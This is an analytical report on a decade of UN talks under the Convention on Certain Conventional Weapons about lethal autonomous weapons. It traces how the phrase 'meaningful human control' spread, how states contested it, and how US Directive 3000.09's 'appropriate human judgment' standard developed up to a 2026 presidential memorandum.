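# How national positions on autonomous weapons shifted across a decade of UN talks

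## The UN talks and how they reach decisions

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss whether such weapons need their own international rules. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on particular kinds of arms, and call the weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. The talks have produced no binding rules, but they have produced a list of guiding principles, a long series of drafts and, in September 2026, a set of elements for a possible instrument, to which no government formally objected. In November 2026, the treaty's member states gave their expert group two more years and put off deciding whether the result will be binding (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous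 weapons*, 2026).

### Two weapons already in service

The definition covers weapons much older than the talks. Many warships carry a close-in defence gun such as the American Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre cannon that shoots at incoming missiles and aircraft. In automatic mode, the system searches for objects, identifies threats to the ship, tracks them and fires. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers the last three kilometres in about ten seconds, too little time for a sailor to approve each burst. The crew instead decides in advance when to switch on the automatic mode, and can switch it off.

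The Israeli Harpy automates more of the attack. It is a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles over an area and destroys itself when it strikes. Its crew sets a search area and launches it. The Harpy then flies there, searches for radar emissions of the kinds stored in its memory and dives onto the source. Nobody picks the particular radar, and a long time may pass between launch and strike.

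Neither weapon depends on recent artificial intelligence. Both fit the short definition of autonomous weapons in UN guidance cited by JURIST, as weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. States also disputed how much of this range a text on LAWS should cover.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already applies to both. Delegates return constantly to four of its rules:

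- **Distinction** obliges attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, and never at civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality** forbids an attack when the attacker should expect harm to civilians that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- **Precautions in attack** oblige those who plan and carry out an attack to verify the target, to choose means that keep civilian harm low, and to call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.
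- **Legal review** obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

The duty of legal review comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that some military powers, including the United States, Israel and Türkiye, have not joined.

The Harpy illustrates the difficulty. Its sensor can recognise a radar signal, but the signal carries no information about who is standing beside the antenna. Someone therefore has to estimate the civilian harm before launch, knowing only roughly where and when the weapon will strike. According to JURIST, Russia contended at the 2026 conference that existing IHL already governs autonomous technologies, while most participating governments held that the laws of war were not made with automated targeting in mind.

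### A framework treaty with five protocols

The CCW's prohibitions are all in protocols annexed to the treaty, while its main text contains general provisions on joining the treaty and adding to it, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Protocol I bans weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect. Protocol II, amended in 1996, restricts mines, booby traps and similar devices. Protocol III protects civilians from incendiary weapons. Protocol IV prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently. Protocol V, the newest, dates from 2003 and covers unexploded and abandoned munitions after the fighting ends. Protocol IV is a useful precedent for supporters of a new treaty because the parties adopted it in 1995, before anyone had used a blinding laser in war.

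A state that joins the CCW chooses which of its protocols to accept but must accept at least two, according to the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance*. Each protocol binds only the states that join it. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, updated in March 2025, lists 128 High Contracting Parties, the states bound by the treaty. Of these, 121 have joined Protocol I and 99 have joined Protocol V. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Ukraine are parties to the CCW, while Iran, North Korea, Syria and Indonesia are not. Egypt signed in 1981 and never ratified, so it can attend and submit papers but has no say in decisions.

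Under Article 8 of the Convention, any party may propose a protocol on a type of weapon that existing protocols do not cover, but all parties must agree to adopt it. So a government that never intends to join a protocol on autonomous weapons can still prevent the others from adopting one within the CCW.

### Consensus

Consensus in the CCW means that no party formally objects. This requires less than a unanimous vote, because a government that dislikes a text can stay silent and let it pass. It is still very demanding, since a single objection blocks a decision.

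The practice of deciding by consensus has a thin formal basis. When the Third Review Conference adopted its rules of procedure, the president read out a statement on Rule 34, which the United Nations' *Report of the Third Review Conference* (2006) reproduces. It affirmed that the parties had "proceeded on the basis of consensus" and that "no decisions have been taken by vote". A preparatory committee had recommended the same sentence for the Second Review Conference. The statement describes past practice and does not ban voting. The mandates of the expert group on LAWS, however, require consensus. Under the 2023 mandate, set out in the United Nations' *Final report* (2025), the group "shall conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus".

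The parties follow the same practice on procedural matters. They often settle appointments by a written "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless someone objects before a deadline. The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) records that they chose the Brazilian diplomat Flávio Damico to chair the expert group this way in February 2022. States can also bargain over rules that usually pass without comment. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, describes an annual meeting that went ahead only in informal mode, after Russia made its agreement to the rules of procedure conditional on restrictions for observers. Varella writes for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that campaigns for a treaty, and the tone is hostile to Russia. In September 2025 three regional groups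 reported that they could not find a candidate to chair the next annual meeting. A Ugandan diplomat eventually agreed to chair it on the understanding that it would last one day instead of three and hold no general debate.

### Bodies and mandates

The CCW makes decisions at an annual Meeting of the High Contracting Parties and at a Review Conference held about every five years. Either can give tasks to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Despite the name, the GGE on LAWS consists of government delegations. It is open to every party, and observer states, international organisations and campaign groups also attend. It normally meets for ten days a year and can only report and recommend. Its mandate, a sentence or two that governments negotiate word by word, determines what it may do. The table follows the overview in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* up to 2025,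 and UN documents and press accounts after that.

| Dates | Body | Task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | Three informal Meetings of Experts | Discuss questions about LAWS | Reports to the annual meetings |
| December 2016 | Fifth Review Conference | Review the treaty | Creation of the GGE |
| 2017–2019 | GGE | Examine issues raised by LAWS | Eleven guiding principles |
| 2020–2021 | GGE | Clarify and develop a "normative and operational framework" | No agreed conclusions |
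| December 2021 | Sixth Review Conference | Review the treaty | Renewed GGE, no negotiating mandate |
| 2022–2023 | GGE | Consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures" | Two consensus reports |
| November 2023 | Annual meeting | Set the next mandate | First three-year mandate |
| 2024–2026 | GGE | Formulate elements of an instrument, "without prejudging its nature" | Consensus report, September 2026 |
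| November 2026 | Seventh Review Conference | Review the treaty, set the next mandate | Mandate to "elaborate" an instrument, 2027–2028 |

The verbs in the third column determine what the Group could produce. A mandate to "discuss" gives it no authority to write anything, while a mandate to "elaborate possible measures" allows it to produce nearly anything or nothing. The 2023 mandate went further and required the Group to agree on the elements of a possible instrument "without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty, a political declaration or a technical guide, so the last four words allowed governments that wanted a treaty and governments that opposed one to work on the same draft. Agreement on the elements would therefore leave their legal force undecided. Le Poidevin (2026), describing the last stretch of work for Reuters, called the text under discussion non-binding.

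The Group's mandate was to finish "preferably before the end of 2025", but it finished on 4 September 2026, the last day of its last session.

### What counts as evidence of a position

A government rarely sets out its position on autonomous weapons in one document. The position has to be pieced together from different kinds of records, some of which are stronger evidence than others.

Oral statements are the most plentiful source. They are good evidence of what a delegation wanted others to hear on a given day, and they are often the only place where a government explains why it objects to a phrase. But delegates improvise, and a remark in a drafting session may be a bargaining move. The transcripts can also contain errors, because the UN now publishes ones made by speech-recognition software, with a notice that they are not official records. In the transcript of 4 September 2026, Türkiye's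 delegate opposes any step towards "a legally binding instrument or laws", but almost certainly said "on LAWS". Another transcript from that month gives the name of the GGE's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, as "Bos Indenbosch". Readers cannot always check the recording, because the UN has since cut the audio of the 4 September meeting from more than three hours to nine minutes. A written version of the statement, where a delegation supplies one, is the better source for a quotation.

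A working paper carries more weight. One or more governments submit it under their own names, the UN numbers it, and several officials at home have usually cleared it. The 2022 session received ten. Eleven states, from Argentina to Uruguay, sponsored a complete draft of a sixth protocol, while Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed a set of principles and good practices. Each list of sponsors is firm evidence that those governments supported that text in that year. It does not show who drafted the paper or what each sponsor gave up to join, and a missing name may mean opposition, indifference or a small, overworked mission. For the shortened annual meeting of 2025, which had no general debate, the nineteen working papers are the main evidence of what governments thought.

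From 2024 the Chair, in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text", a draft set of elements that he revised after each round of comments. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes six full or partial versions from the sessions and the months between them, and UNODA posted further ones dated December 2025 and June 2026. Comparing versions is the best way to date the arrival or disappearance of a phrase. But each draft records only the Chair's estimate of what delegations might accept. A phrase's presence in the text does not mean that any government has agreed to it, and a deletion does not show which state asked for it. Outsiders sometimes cannot find out. Reaching Critical Will complained that the talks on the 2023 mandate were closed to civil society. For the November 2026 mandate, the fullest account of the drafting is Løvold (2026), *Russia and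 the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a newsletter from the pro-treaty organisation Lex International that relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors.

A report adopted by consensus is the strongest evidence of common ground that the process can produce, because any party could have blocked it and none did. The extent of that common ground depends on the wording. The 2022 report lists options that delegations had proposed, including a binding instrument, a non-binding one and no further legal measures. Every party could accept the list because it committed nobody to any of the options.

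States can join a consensus while disagreeing about what the text means. On 4 September 2026, a few hours before the Group adopted its final report, Türkiye announced that it was ready to join the consensus and then read out its conditions. It understood the word "must" in the text to restate only duties that each state already had. Its delegate noted that Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I and denied that accepting the wording meant recognising it as customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whatever treaties they have signed. Türkiye also understood the references to human control and judgement to create no new standard. The delegate asked for the statement to go on the record. Türkiye therefore accepted the word "must" but expressly refused any new obligation, a refusal that someone reading only the adopted paragraphs may well miss.

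The UN General Assembly counts votes and records each government's yes, no or abstention, which the CCW never does. Countries outside the CCW can vote too. The Assembly usually votes on a resolution twice, first in its disarmament committee and some weeks later in plenary, so two slightly different totals for the same text can both be correct. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. This total is evidence of support for the resolution as a whole, including any vague wording that helped attract votes. General Assembly resolutions do not oblige states to conclude a treaty, and a government can vote yes in New York and still object to a negotiating mandate in Geneva three weeks later.

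## Meaningful human control: where the phrase came from and who adopted it

"Meaningful human control" is probably the best-known phrase in the debate on autonomous weapons. Article 36, a British non-profit that shares its name with the treaty article on legal review of weapons, introduced it in April 2013. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, shows that an expert group had used the words "human control" in 2010 and the Pentagon had used them in its 2012 directive on autonomy. But UNIDIR credited Article 36 with the full phrase.

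### A British promise

On 26 March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a junior defence minister, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) was in large part a response to that pledge. Article 36 welcomed the pledge, then compared it with a doctrine note that the Ministry of Defence had issued two years earlier. The note described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for one type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" for the aircraft to fire based on its own sensors, without a supervisor's approval, and that this would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of international humanitarian law. The ministry expected this to be very difficult in practice,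 because distinction and proportionality require sophisticated judgement, but it treated the difficulty as a matter for software testing and better artificial intelligence.

A government could both keep the promise and follow the doctrine. Someone always decides where an aircraft goes and what it looks for, so every weapon is under human control in a minimal sense. Article 36 added "meaningful" to rule out control this minimal.

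*Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), Article 36's memorandum for diplomats at the CCW's annual meeting that November, gave the reasoning for requiring meaningful human control. It argued that no state was likely to defend a weapon that roamed at will and killed people without reporting back, but that a person who pressed a fire button every time a light came on, with no other information, would not be in control either. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Roff and Moyes derived the whole requirement from these two premises.

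The wording also shifted the debate from what future machines might be able to do, which delegates could speculate about for years, to what a commander must know and decide before an attack. Governments could already answer that for weapons they owned, so Article 36 asked delegates what constitutes meaningful human control "over individual attacks" and suggested that they start with their existing arsenals.

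Article 36's own example was the sensor-fused munition, such as the German SMArt 155 artillery shell. After its release over a chosen area, the munition searches for a limited time for something that matches a profile in its programming, such as the heat of a tank's engine, and strikes the first match. A tractor, a lorry or a school bus might also match. The commander knows the size of the search area and decides its position shortly before launch, but has no further control over what the munition strikes there. If the area is small and the time short, the commander can be expected to know what else is there. Article 36 wanted governments to say how tight the limits on area and time had to be. It feared that without an answer, militaries would let weapons operate alone over ever wider areas for ever longer periods.

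### The expert meetings of 2014 to 2016

The idea spread within weeks. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council that people should "retain meaningful control over weapons of war", according to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Article 36 had helped to found, made the principle one of its central messages before the first CCW Meeting of Experts in May 2014.

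Much of the record of that meeting comes from the campaign's coordinator, Wareham, whose *Report on Activities* (2014) summarised the speeches of some forty governments from notes, in a few sentences each. She was a partisan observer, but her summary of the Norwegian speech agrees with the text Norway published, *CCW Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014). Sources for the following two years include the work of Vincent Boulanin at SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. *Humanitarian arms control* (Boulanin and Grip) cited the official statements of 2014, and *Mapping the Debate on LAWS at the CCW* (Boulanin, 2016) added those of 2015 and interviews with officials. Reaching Critical Will (2015) reported on the annual meeting of November 2015.

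| Government | Date | Position on "meaningful human control" | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 13 May 2014 | Defined fully autonomous weapons partly by its absence | Norway |
| Austria | 16 May 2014 | Weapons without it contravene IHL; states should freeze their programmes | Wareham |
| Germany | 16 May 2014 | Important to maintain it over decisions of life and death | Wareham |
| Argentina | 16 May 2014 | "Paramount importance" of focusing on the concept | Wareham |
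| Netherlands | 13 November 2014 | Worth exploring further in relation to targeting | Boulanin and Grip |
| Pakistan | 16 May 2014 | "Vague", and unsatisfactory as an alternative to a ban | Wareham |
| India | 2014–2015 | Warned against a "rush to judgement" | Boulanin |
| France | 2014–2015 | Doubted that anyone could put it into practice; preferred to discuss predictability | Boulanin |
| Israel | November 2015 | Too "vague" | Reaching Critical Will |
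| United States | November 2015 | "Too narrow", and equivalent to a ban | Reaching Critical Will |

Pakistan and the United States thus objected for opposite reasons. Pakistan wanted a ban and suspected that governments would accept a requirement of human control instead, while the United States did not want a ban and suspected that the requirement amounted to one. Some campaigners confirmed the American suspicion. Human Rights Watch (2015) told delegates that the term "simply mirrors our call for a comprehensive ban", since a duty to maintain control has the same result as a prohibition. The Netherlands and Switzerland saw the term as a useful framework for discussion. Because it could mean either a ban or an alternative to one, it easily won support, but a government's use of it did not show which meaning the government had accepted.

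Counts of supporters need the same caution. Boulanin found that 18 delegations used the phrase at the April 2015 meeting, and separately listed 18 countries that welcomed it as a framework. Only 15 countries are on both lists. Argentina, Brazil and Ecuador used the phrase but are not listed as welcoming it, while Greece, Norway and Sierra Leone are listed as welcoming it but did not use it at the meeting. The supporters included Germany, Japan, South Korea, Mexico and South Africa, but no permanent member of the UN Security Council. Boulanin recorded clear reservations from Australia, Canada, France, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States, and placed China, India and Russia in a separate group of cautious military powers, some of which found the concept unsatisfactory.

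Wareham had counted more generously, calling meaningful human control the main point of common ground in May 2014 and naming France and the United Kingdom among the states that had stressed it. Both governments did favour some form of human control, which is probably what she counted. Russia is a similar case. In November 2015 its delegation welcomed that year's expert meeting for having "reaffirmed the importance of upholding meaningful human control". But this was a friendly remark in a speech, and a year earlier Russia had doubted whether the discussions should continue at all.

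The French ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, who chaired the 2014 meeting, wrote in his report that delegations had called meaningful human control a useful notion in "many interventions", while others thought it required further study. He issued the report on his own responsibility, so governments never adopted it.

The Netherlands went further than most in turning the phrase into policy. Two official advisory councils, the CAVV and AIV, concluded in *Autonomous weapon systems* (2015) that the use of autonomous weapons must always involve meaningful human control, and the government accepted the criterion. The Dutch view, which is far from a ban, gives weight to decisions that people make before launch, such as setting the target criteria and deciding to deploy the weapon, even if nobody can intervene afterwards. The councils' later report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), kept the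 requirement but also urged the government to support a ban on fully autonomous systems and regulation of semi-autonomous ones.

The British government never adopted the word "meaningful", which Article 36 had introduced with British policy in mind. It did eventually accept that "human control" needed a definition when, according to Article 36's *UK government*, it called working definitions of LAWS and of human control "an essential first step" for the 2017 talks. In 2022 the government chose its own wording, saying that systems that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" would be unacceptable, according to UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*.

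### Attempts to say what it requires

UNIDIR noticed in 2014 that people had begun to drop "over individual attacks" from the end of Article 36's phrase. It observed that listeners could take the rest to mean control over weapon systems in general, or over the functions of selecting and attacking targets. These are different demands, since a navy can control its Phalanx guns as equipment while nobody decides on any particular burst of fire.

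Article 36's own version, from the 2013 paper, has three requirements:

- **Information.** The operator and those who plan the attack need adequate information on the target area, on why the system has proposed a given object as a target, on the aims of the mission, and on the immediate and longer-term effects of the weapon there.
- **Action.** A person must take a positive step to start the attack.
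- **Accountability.** Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

One attack may include several objects, but control is no longer meaningful when a weapon goes on to further attacks that each need a new assessment of the target, surroundings and effects. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of academics, proposed a stricter version in May 2014. It requires the commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, time to deliberate, and a way to call the attack off quickly.

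In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, started from how armed forces already use weapons and asked what the accepted cases have in common. A pilot who fires at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range sees only what sensors and computers supply, has seconds to decide, and leaves a computer on the missile to steer it. A soldier entering a room may have a fraction of a second. A bomber crew may strike a target that other people chose and checked days earlier. Horowitz and Scharre thought that people were in control in all of these cases, and identified three components of that control. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is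 lawful. Third, designers have built and tested the weapon, and trainers have prepared its operators, so that control over it is effective.

Horowitz and Scharre required a human decision about "the use of weapons", whereas Article 36 required one about each attack. A crew that switches a defensive gun to automatic mode has made a decision about the use of a weapon, even if it does not decide on each attack. Horowitz and Scharre's version also drops accountability as a separate requirement, because they expected it to follow once people decide knowingly.

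Philosophers came to the subject a little later. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven borrowed "guidance control" from the debate on free will. It is roughly the control people have when they act from a disposition that is their own and responds to reasons. They turned it into two design conditions. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the "tracing" condition, any outcome must be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who is in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible.

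Neither condition requires anyone to be watching when the weapon fires. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but still fails the tracing condition. A Harpy responds only to radar signals, so it fails the tracking condition unless its crew keeps it away from places where civilians could be near the antenna. The account explains well why control can be absent when a human is present, but it gives a commander little help in deciding how large a search area is too large.

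The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in promoting IHL, started from that practical end. At an expert meeting that the ICRC held in March 2014, participants agreed that people should keep control over selecting and attacking targets, and were less clear about what would make it meaningful. Its position of May 2021 translated control into limits that one can write into orders or software. It wanted states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to regulate all others through a combination of four kinds of limit:

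- on the types of target, for example only objects that are military objectives by nature, such as a military radar;
- on the duration, geographical area and scale of use, so that a person can judge and control the specific attack;
- on the situations of use, for example only where there are no civilians or civilian objects;
- on the way people and machine work together, so that someone can supervise effectively, intervene in time and switch the weapon off.

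For the Harpy, this replaces a dispute about a word with questions that can be answered in numbers, such as how many square kilometres, how many hours, and how far from the nearest village. The supervision requirement is the hardest to meet. In 2014, UNIDIR had already asked how people could keep control when an enemy jams the link to the weapon, or when two equally advanced opponents fight faster than people can follow. Militaries want autonomy partly for those situations.

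### Objections and replies

The most common complaint about the term is that it is vague. In *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (April 2016), the U.S. delegation said that many delegations and experts found the term subjective and therefore hard to understand, and that it shared their concern. Horowitz and Scharre, who were trying to rescue the concept, also warned that without a definition it might become "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that appears to settle questions it leaves open.

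UNIDIR answered that IHL treaties use "unnecessary suffering" and "indiscriminate effects" without defining them. This is a good answer to anyone who wants a full definition before negotiations begin, but it is less reassuring because military lawyers have had generations to argue about unnecessary suffering, while "meaningful human control" was only a year old in 2014. A better reply is that the rival wordings are no clearer. Article 36 never insisted on the word "meaningful", and in 2014 it asked states to reaffirm "meaningful (or sufficient or appropriate)" human control (Article 36, 2014). Replacing "meaningful" with "appropriate" makes the phrase no less vague, which suggests that governments were divided over the word "control".

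A second criticism is that the requirement would outlaw weapons that navies and armies have used for decades without protest. Horowitz and Scharre count at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can fire at incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft under human supervision. The criticism succeeds against the stricter academic version, because nobody can call back a thrown stone and, as Horowitz and Scharre pointed out, people have fought without full awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult.

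Some versions of meaningful human control permit automatic weapons already in use. Norway told the first expert meeting that some highly automatic weapons operate within such tight limits of space and time "that meaningful human control is ensured". Horowitz and Scharre reached the same conclusion about defensive guns, whose crews set the rules of engagement and control the automatic mode. It remains uncertain how the standard applies to weapons like the Harpy, whose crew never approves the particular target. UNIDIR noted Scharre's observation that few countries had deployed such weapons although the technology was fairly accessible. A definition that settled the question would have required either some government to give up a weapon or the campaign to give up a principle.

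The legal objection is more fundamental. British ministers said in March 2013 that existing IHL was sufficient, and Horowitz and Scharre asked what problem a further rule would solve if an autonomous weapon could meet every requirement of IHL, including distinction and proportionality.

Supporters have given two replies, which do not fit together perfectly. The first is that the requirement is already in the law. Commanders must weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and they have no formula for doing so. The decision takes a moral judgement by someone who is free to get it wrong, so Article 36 argued that handing it to software would change the nature of the law and not merely its application. The Dutch councils likewise called human control essential for complying with distinction, proportionality and precautions. If the law already requires human control, a new treaty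 looks unnecessary. The second reply is that states need to set out the rule anyway. Article 36 pointed to the Ministry of Defence, which had read the same law and concluded that an aircraft could lawfully fire on its own. If the ministry had misread the law, states should make the rule explicit, and if it had read the law correctly, they needed a new rule. That argument seems sound to me as far as it goes, although it depends on already wanting the rule.

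The other reply concedes that the requirement is new but defends it as a way to preserve responsibility. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence units shot down two coalition aircraft in separate incidents, killing their crews. Horowitz and Scharre cited these incidents to show how a system can select a wrong target that no human chose, so that perhaps nobody answers for the error. Sweden told the 2014 meeting that states are legally responsible for the weapons they use, however many people and machines share the decision. This solves only part of the problem, because a state's responsibility does not put any individual on trial, and fear of trial is part of what makes commanders careful.

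### The phrase in agreed texts, and in 2025 and 2026

"Meaningful human control" seems never to have entered the operative paragraphs of a consensus report. The eleven guiding principles of 2019 refer to "human responsibility" and "human-machine interaction". The Chair's rolling text referred to "context-appropriate" human judgement and control, and when Türkiye explained its position on the final report in September 2026, it spoke of references to human control and judgement. The phrase probably came closest to an official outcome in Simon-Michel's non-binding report of 2014.

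By then Article 36, which coined the phrase, had largely stopped insisting on it. Writing for the group in *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons*, Minor and Moyes (2025) said the November 2024 draft already contained several core elements of meaningful control, including limits on the types of targets and on the duration, geographical scope and scale of an operation. Their main complaint on this point was that the draft did not clearly require users to understand a system and its likely effects in the place where they use it.

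Human Rights Watch took the same view in January 2026. It asked for an explicit ban on any system that by its nature excludes meaningful human control. It accepted the Chair's "context-appropriate" wording for the text, saying that the characterisation mattered more than the term. The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, kept to the original wording. On 4 March 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the expert group that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control, and that users' working understanding of a system is a key component of that control.

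After the Review Conference of November 2026 failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty, the ICRC expressed regret and again called for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force, JURIST reported.

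## Appropriate human judgment: the United States' alternative

When Article 36 published its phrase in 2013, the United States already had one of its own. In November 2012 Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department reissued the directive in January 2023 and kept those words. The think tank CNAS (2023) called the phrase a centrepiece of the American position at the UN and thought any change to it would have been very significant.

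### What the directive requires

The core sentence sets a standard for what a weapon's design must make possible, but leaves open how much judgement a commander must use in a given attack. Separately, anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must do so "with appropriate care" and within the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. The armed services must also certify that they have trained operators to exercise appropriate judgement.

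Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon that selects and engages targets on its own counts as autonomous even if a supervisor can override it. The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, covered weapons that act without further intervention by a "human operator". The 2023 definition says only "operator", but the meaning is the same because its glossary defines an operator as a person. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. So a missile that homes in on an aircraft the pilot has chosen is semi-autonomous, while a Harpy looking for any radar of a stored type is autonomous.

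Both kinds must pass rigorous checks of hardware and software and realistic trials against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask an operator for more input. Its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, show what state the weapon is in and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The department's 2023 glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than to zero.

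Some autonomous weapons also need approval from two under secretaries of defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. At the first review, the officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgment in the weapon's planned use, that it accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. At the second, they require demonstrated results from tests and training, and a finished legal review.

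Four groups of weapons skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attack, provided that they target objects and not people;
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against objects, an exemption new in 2023;
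- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, as some forms of electronic attack do.

The Phalanx gun belongs to the second group. Weapons in all four groups still have to meet the design standard and pass the tests. The directive does not cover mines, cyber capabilities, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator guides by hand.

The US policy does not ban autonomous weapons. Its exemptions for defensive systems do not cover autonomous weapons that select people as targets, but three officials may approve such weapons. The first exemption also depends on how the military intends to use a weapon, not on what the weapon could do. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) points out that some fielded weapons are technically able to run without an operator and count as semi-autonomous only because of policy.

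One Pentagon official described the 2023 revision as "a clarification, not a major change", according to DoD ManTech. The main differences are these:

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Core phrase | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | The same |
| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon works as anticipated | Give "sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time and geographic area |
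| Semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that loses its link | Must not start selecting targets by itself | No separate rule |
| Waiver for urgent military need | Can lift the senior review but not the legal review | Can lift the senior review; no exception for the legal review |

The official's description is mostly fair. The missing rule on lost links matters less than it seems, because under either version a drone designed to pick its own targets when the link fails would need senior approval. The waiver does loosen the policy, but only to a limited extent, because a separate paragraph of the 2023 text still requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews and the design standard does not change.

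### The version ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an updated directive within 90 days and a yearly review after that. The yearly review gives the directive its first fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline for the update fell on 3 September, the day before the expert group in Geneva adopted its final report. The Pentagon had not released the new version by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), and no report of its publication had appeared by the start of December. The 2023 text is therefore the latest public version, and it is not known whether the new one will keep the phrase.

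The memorandum does not contain the phrase. Trump asked for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and for a directive that respects the chain of command. He defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. The word is a striking choice because US diplomats had spent years arguing that "control" was the wrong term. It is probably weak evidence of whether the United States will keep the phrase, since the passage concerns AI across the whole national security apparatus rather than the decision to attack.

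Trump also blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". This side of the order worried Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, who asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgement. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* put the order in the context of a dispute earlier in the year, when the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

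### Judgement and control

In Geneva the American delegation first objected that "meaningful human control" was subjective, then argued for its own wording. The fullest statement of its case is a working paper of August 2018, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*. Its premise is that people and machines should interact so that the machine carries out what commanders and operators intend. The delegation wanted to judge a weapon by whether force is applied where people intended, rather than by how much they handle the weapon.

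The delegation therefore rejected any "one-size-fits-all" level of required human involvement, because the right level depends on the weapon, the kind of fighting and even the particular function within a weapon. A sailor defending a ship has seconds to decide, while a planner choosing a building to bomb may have days. A single rule would either be too strict for the sailor to defend the ship in time or so loose that it barely constrained the planner.

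The delegation then distinguished judgement over the use of force from control over the weapon. An operator might control every function of a weapon but exercise hardly any judgement, pressing a button by reflex whenever the computer recommends a strike. Conversely, a commander might exercise judgement by studying an area, choosing a weapon and setting its limits with great care, but have no control after launch.

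Article 36 had used nearly the same button example in 2013. It concluded that the person pressing the button was not in control in any meaningful sense, while the Americans concluded that the person was in control but was not exercising judgement. In this case, the two sides disagree only about words. Their substantive disagreement, which had already divided Article 36 from Horowitz and Scharre, is over whether people must judge each attack or may decide once to activate the weapon.

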